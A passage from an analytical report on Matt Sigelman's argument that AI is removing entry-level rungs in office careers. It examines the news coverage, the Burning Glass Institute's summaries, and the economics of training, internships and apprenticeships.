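Sigelman's own emphasis varies between interviews. In the same spring, he told Galvin that AI's effect on entry-level hiring was more than speculation. He hadn't necessarily changed his mind, because a glut and a missing rung can exist together, but a reporter who wants one quotation can find one to support either.

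The Atlantic's *The job market for young people is brutal. Is AI to blame?* (2026) called the Journal's headline "representative" of a story that was "wrong—or at least premature". That criticism of the headline is mostly fair. But the magazine also claimed that almost every available data point was evidence against AI as the cause, which is hard to reconcile with the payroll records and the comparison of firms that adopted AI with firms that didn't. Sigelman's argument is also narrower than the one The Atlantic rejected, since it concerns hiring in certain jobs and not graduate unemployment as a whole.

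By autumn 2026 the idea was in common use among commentators. In Fortune, Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, described beginners' routine work as a subsidy for their training that AI has now cut (*Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along*, 2026). In Newsweek, Greathouse gave employers a similar warning about their future managers (*AI is breaking the career ladder. We need a career lattice*, 2026). She also asked for "a measured response, not panic", and cited an International Labour Organization finding that AI is more likely to transform jobs than to replace them.

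Some of that year's news stories were careful. The headline on Gaines's August article contrasted graduates' belief that AI was hurting them with the view of economists who "aren't so sure", and she interviewed people on both sides. On November 23, Irwin and Brown of Axios reported the institute's estimate of 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs under a headline that didn't mention AI. They wrote that AI "may be to blame" and devoted a paragraph to the researchers' caution about interest rates and pandemic hiring. NPR interviewed Sigelman the same day.

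Near the end of the Axios story, Irwin and Brown turn, oddly, from the institute's report to a future in which AI permanently and severely reduces the demand for workers, and to the economist Gene Sperling's proposals for maintaining full employment. They don't attribute that future to Sigelman, but a quick reader could take it as the natural conclusion of his research. He has told interviewers that he sees little evidence for such a future.

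### What happened to the jobs that open up

News coverage largely left out the other half of Sigelman's argument, that AI makes some jobs easier to enter. Neither the Journal's article nor the Post's mentions it. Axios reported the "fewer rungs" in the title of the November report but left out the "new bridges", which are new routes from one job to another.

Even sympathetic coverage had started to lose the point that AI can make some technical jobs easier to learn. Futuro Health's introduction to its podcast describes AI agents taking over entry-level work. Sigelman is more open in the words it quotes, where he sees questions about "how AI helps people get into work" as well as about whether they can move up. *The Most Durable Jobs in the AI Era*, an interview in the newsletter Humanist, uses "the other half of the automation story" to mean jobs that AI can't do, rather than technical jobs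 that AI has made easier to learn.

Both sides of the argument appeared mainly where Sigelman's co-author, Fuller, had time to explain them. The title of his episode on Serfaty's podcast Mindworks mentioned both "mastery" and "growth" roles.

Reporters had a reasonable excuse for leaving out Sigelman's forecast that AI will open some technical jobs to more people. A graduate who has sent out dozens of applications is easier to find and interview than someone who might one day become a database architect because of AI. There was also little evidence for the forecast, since employers have been hiring fewer young software developers, one of the jobs it says will open up. The Post did report that retailers and health care companies want more workers with data or AI skills, and that the number of employers hiring from Carnegie Mellon's computer science school rose from 267 in 2022 to 367 in 2025.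 Sigelman thought this spread might be healthy. But these graduates are highly trained, and his forecast is about people with less technical training.

### The institute's own titles and summaries

The Burning Glass Institute sometimes contributed to the simpler reading. The day after the Journal story, it posted the headline and the two sentences beneath it, about chatbots doing the chores that used to train beginners. It added nothing about lean staffing or the glut, so anyone who learned of the story there would have seen AI named as the only cause. Later that year the institute described other coverage more fully. In its note on an October CNBC story, *For first-time job hunters, a college degree isn't unlocking the opportunities* (2025), it listed economic uncertainty and lean staffing along with automation. In its note on a Forbes article, *Troubling Back-To-School Job News For College-Goers*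 (2025), it blamed "structural shifts" without naming AI.

The title *No Country for Young Grads* doesn't mention AI either, but two of the four causes that Levanon and colleagues list in the institute's summary involve AI. An editor who had to choose one of the four would probably choose AI.

The summary of *No Country* also uses "expertise upheaval" more narrowly than the report of that name, published the same month. In that report, Sigelman and colleagues use the term for both effects, and in its summary they promise to map the roles that open up as well as those that become harder to enter. The *No Country* summary describes the upheaval only as a force "eliminating many junior tasks". The institute's notice for the *Harvard Business Review* article had included both effects, with opportunities closing for some people and opening for others. The institute had therefore already left the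 new opportunities out of its summary of its most quoted report before reporters omitted them.

The November 2026 report restored it. Its subtitle, as the Burning Glass Institute lists it, describes AI as "narrowing the first rung of office careers" and also "opening new routes between jobs". But the subtitle presents AI's role as a fact, while the researchers warn inside the report that other forces may explain part of the gap. The "may" in the Axios story was closer to their findings than the subtitle was.

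## What does Sigelman want employers and colleges to do, and would it work?

Sigelman wants employers to train beginners deliberately, because beginners will no longer learn through routine work. He wants colleges to give students real work experience before they graduate. Research on internships and apprenticeships suggests that both help the people who get them. But employers have to supply most of the places, and AI has given them less reason to do so.

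### His own proposals and the co-authored ones

Sigelman has made his own proposals mostly in interviews, and they are fairly general. He told Nafez that there are "no easy answers", and that employers must create pipelines for developing expertise or "they will face a drought", even if these don't look like traditional entry-level hiring. In *The Most Durable Jobs in the AI Era*, he asked employers to define more clearly how proficient a new hire has to be. He said colleges should meet that higher standard through internships, co-ops (longer work placements that are part of a degree) and projects for real organizations. Where there aren't enough internships, he suggested simulations.

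In *The Expertise Upheaval*, Sigelman and colleagues advise employers on "reorganizing teams, rebuilding on-ramps, and widening hiring pools". The Burning Glass Institute has since published reports on parts of this program, including *The Internship Imperative*, on internships as a way into a career, and *The 'Consequence' Gap*, on what employers want from entry-level technology workers. According to the subtitle of the institute's November 2026 report, the "new bridges" between jobs are open to "those who can reach them".

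### What a redesigned junior job would contain

The most detailed plan is in the Burning Glass Institute's *Redesigning Early-Career Tech Pathways in the Age of AI* (2026), which the institute produced with NPower, a nonprofit that trains young adults and veterans for technology jobs. The researchers gave more than 500 skills two scores. The automation score shows how far AI can do a task itself, and the augmentation score shows how far AI improves the work of a person who stays in charge. They then scored the skills in 30 registered apprenticeships, which combine a paid job with structured training. Part of the result for data analysts looks like this:

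| Part of the training | Automation | Augmentation | Recommended change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing and testing experimental designs | 43% | 85% | Invest in high-quality training, with AI as an adviser |
| Designing research projects | 49% | 92% | The same |
| Planning data collection and sample sizes | 77% | 83% | Teach apprentices to do it with AI |

Apprentices would spend less time on skills that AI can automate but does little to help people perform, or they would learn to supervise AI doing them. Skills that AI can't do much to automate or assist, such as physical repair, would stay much the same.

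Juniors used to practice on the tasks AI now does, which the Burning Glass Institute lists as quality checks, reconciling records, cleaning data and basic coding. The institute also wants juniors to judge whether AI's output is correct, but someone who has never cleaned a messy dataset may not notice when AI has cleaned one badly. In its summary of *Which Skills Matter Now?*, a report for schools, the institute says that highly automatable skills now demand deeper conceptual understanding. People can understand a task without having done it hundreds of times, but understanding it may not be enough to catch mistakes.

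Juniors also need someone to check their work. In November 2025 the institute and NPower held four roundtables with employers, training providers and funders. They concluded that companies now expect more of new hires but have fewer middle managers to coach them. Their advice to employers includes careful onboarding, clear handbooks and a written account of what good work looks like. Juniors would still need someone to explain what is wrong with a report they have written, which a handbook can't do.

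A more thorough redesign of the job of Fuller's credit analyst might work as follows. The AI would decide the routine applications. To keep some routine practice, the junior would decide a sample of them by hand before seeing the AI's answers, then explain any differences to a senior analyst. She would also sit in on complicated cases well before she could handle one alone. But the firm would be paying her to do work that its software had already done, and paying a senior analyst to discuss it.

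BHEF analyzed a common entry-level role in tax and audit and found that it was already shifting from routine tasks toward higher-order ones. This is evidence about the skills the job requires, but employers can raise their requirements without teaching anyone to meet them.

The Wall Street Journal's July 2025 story described two companies that were training juniors more deliberately. Williams had added a two-day course taught by senior executives. Carlyle, which said it had kept its entry-level hiring steady, was training junior staff to use AI. Neither case includes a measure of results, such as whether juniors became competent sooner or stayed longer, and Carlyle's steady hiring doesn't show what its beginners learn. Williams's course can't replace several years of practice, though it may be valuable.

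### Hiring from a wider pool

If AI supplies some of the technical knowledge a job requires, employers can consider people without the usual degree or experience. The institute suggests that they accept project portfolios, certifications and experience from related jobs instead of requiring "3 years of experience". NPower, in a summary of the project a month later, recommended that employers help validate these alternatives. This would help beginners who can't get the experience employers want until one hires them.

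But employers have made similar promises before. *Towards a New Skills Paradigm* (2026), by the workplace consultancy Seramount, cites the institute's own 2024 study of skills-based hiring, which means choosing people for their skills rather than their degrees. The number of roles for which employers dropped degree requirements quadrupled between 2014 and 2023, but the change made a difference in fewer than 1 in 700 hires in the last year studied. A human resources chief told Seramount that degrees and credentials are still the fastest way to get through 4,000 applications.

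A portfolio takes longer to judge than a degree. Unless employers get a quick and reliable way to assess portfolios, they will probably keep using the degree, especially when they have many graduates to choose from.

### Work experience before graduation

Sigelman's advice to colleges rests on better evidence. *From College to Career* (Clayton, Torpey-Saboe and Ghosh, 2023) cites a Harvard review of more than 530 papers on the move from college to work. The review named internships as one of the few practices that were both feasible and backed by substantial research. Hora, Thompson and colleagues (2023) cite research showing that graduates who had interned were 13% to 14% more likely to get an interview. A graduate who would otherwise get 10 interviews from 100 applications would get about 11.

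That advantage is real but modest, and it reflects what employers think of internships more than what students learn in them. Sigelman is asking for much more, about five years' worth of skill before a graduate's first job. One short internship can't provide that. In *Unpacking the Landscape of Internships*, Salerno (2024) analyzed about 1.15 million of the institute's records on people with bachelor's degrees and found that most students who intern do so only once, usually in their third year and often briefly.

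The records miss some experience. Salerno left out required clinical placements, and the Burning Glass Institute (2025) noted in a presentation on Virginia that students often omit "intern" from their job titles. A nursing student may write "medical assistant", for example. But the undercount matters most in health care and much less in the office professions Sigelman worries about.

There also aren't enough internships. The Business-Higher Education Forum's *Internships Are Essential but Don't Scale* reports that 3.6 million US students completed one in 2023, while another 4.6 million wanted one and couldn't get it. The average number of applications per internship then doubled between 2023 and 2025, according to figures from the student jobs site Handshake cited by the State Council of Higher Education for Virginia. One business in Northern Virginia receives about 700 applications for each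 posting.

The institute's study of high school students in Colorado, by Erik Leiden, Katherine Townsend Kiernan and Isis Artze-Vega, found an even tighter limit. Between 2018 and 2024, employers there posted one internship open to high school students for every 27 graduates. One posting can cover several places, so more than one student in 27 may have been able to get an internship. Colorado has invested more in work-based learning than almost any other state, but students already wanted more of it than they could get. The researchers therefore concluded that the limit was employers' willingness and capacity to provide it.

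Colorado's goal is that by 2029 every high school graduate will have earned an industry credential, completed 12 college credits or finished a good work-based learning experience, according to the Burning Glass Institute. Because any one of these is enough, the state could meet its target without employers offering many more places. The researchers propose expanding current programs into neglected industries and regions, making them more useful to employers, and designing simpler ones that fit around the school day. They would also give students credit for what they learn in part-time jobs, which 45,000 Colorado high schoolers already have. Using existing jobs avoids the shortage of places, but restaurant work, for example, won't teach a student to analyze a borrower's credit.

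Sigelman told Nafez that the reasons employers hire fewer beginners also make them less likely to take interns, and that his institute is studying how to make interns' work more valuable to employers. Colleges can add projects and simulations on their own, but if beginners lack practice on real work with an expert nearby, colleges still need employers to provide it.

### Who pays for the training

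A firm pays to train a beginner, who can then take the skill to a competitor, so each firm would like the others to do the training. This problem is much older than AI, and routine work used to make it manageable.

In his September 2026 essay, Harker describes how law firm partners checked first-year associates' documents and often had them redone, and how senior doctors often retook patient histories that residents had taken at 2 a.m. He argues that firms accepted this because they were turning juniors into seniors, and the juniors' work helped offset the cost. He cites Matt Beane's observation that, years before ChatGPT, surgical robots had reduced the time residents spent operating.

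The economists Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo modeled a similar bargain in *Relational Knowledge Transfers* (2017). In their model, a novice who can't afford to buy training works for an expert in exchange for it. The expert teaches her slowly, because once she knows everything she has no reason to stay. If AI can do the novice's work, she has less to offer in exchange for training.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a junior costs a firm $90,000 a year in pay and supervision and does routine work worth $80,000. After three years of training, she is worth $30,000 a year more to the firm than she costs, but half of all trainees leave at that point. Now suppose AI reduces the value of a junior's routine work to $30,000 a year.

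| Situation | Cost of training one junior | Average yearly gain afterward | Years to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $30,000 | $15,000 | 2 |
| After AI | $180,000 | $15,000 | 12 |
| After AI, 60% stay | $180,000 | $18,000 | 10 |
| After AI, junior does work worth $60,000 | $90,000 | $15,000 | 6 |
| After AI, each expert brings three times the gain | $180,000 | $45,000 | 4 |

The third row uses a 20% improvement in retention, the benefit the institute reports for skills-based practices. It helps, but not nearly enough. Giving juniors more valuable work makes a bigger difference. The last row shows why AI might eventually encourage training, if it makes experts as valuable as Fuller expects. But competitors would also bid more for those experts, so the firm that trained them might not keep much of the gain.

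Judged this way, some of Sigelman's advice depends on employers' foresight. He told Galvin that they should treat people as a long-term asset, as they do buildings and machinery, but people, unlike machines, can resign and join a competitor. The prospect of a drought gives employers as a group a reason to train, but each firm has much less reason to do so, since it can hope to hire people others have trained. A firm that did train during a drought would find its experts in especially high demand elsewhere.

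Other proposals do change the calculation. Making interns' work more useful increases the employer's immediate return. Teaching more in college moves part of the cost to students, their families and taxpayers. Better promotion prospects could keep people from leaving, which is partly why Sigelman expects employers to invest in them. An executive at the NPower roundtables called training "the new pension", meaning a benefit that attracts people to an employer. Another participant, from a staffing firm, doubted that companies would accept more training hours when they want a job filled at once.

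Apprenticeships have the best evidence of a return to employers. *Broadening Registered Apprenticeships Can Boost America's Workforce and Grow the Middle Class*, from the Democrats on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, cites a study in which workers who completed an apprenticeship earned 49% more on average. Another study put the employer's return at 44.3%, counting benefits over the five years after training ended. These figures can't be applied directly to office jobs that AI has changed. People who complete an apprenticeship may differ from those who drop out, and an employer whose apprentices leave early won't get five years of benefits. The institute and NPower strongly recommend redesigned apprenticeships but report no results from them yet.

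Subsidies could close some of the gap. In the example, a subsidy of $30,000 a year would cut the time to recover the cost from 12 years to 6. Brookings' *How US employers and educators can build a more nimble education system* argues that employers need incentives before work-based learning can reach the necessary scale. But Sigelman himself says in *The Most Durable Jobs in the AI Era* that studies of federally funded workforce training found little success, and that programs rarely match local demand.

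RAISE US, the institute's partner on the November report, comes closest to addressing who pays. When it launched, Mark Skinner reported that it would design and test new incentives for companies to retrain and redeploy workers, and would judge those incentives by whether people got good jobs and kept them. An incentive to retrain current employees could leave out a 22-year-old whom nobody has hired. To rebuild the first rung, an incentive would have to reward firms for hiring beginners, and preferably for what those beginners can do several years later.
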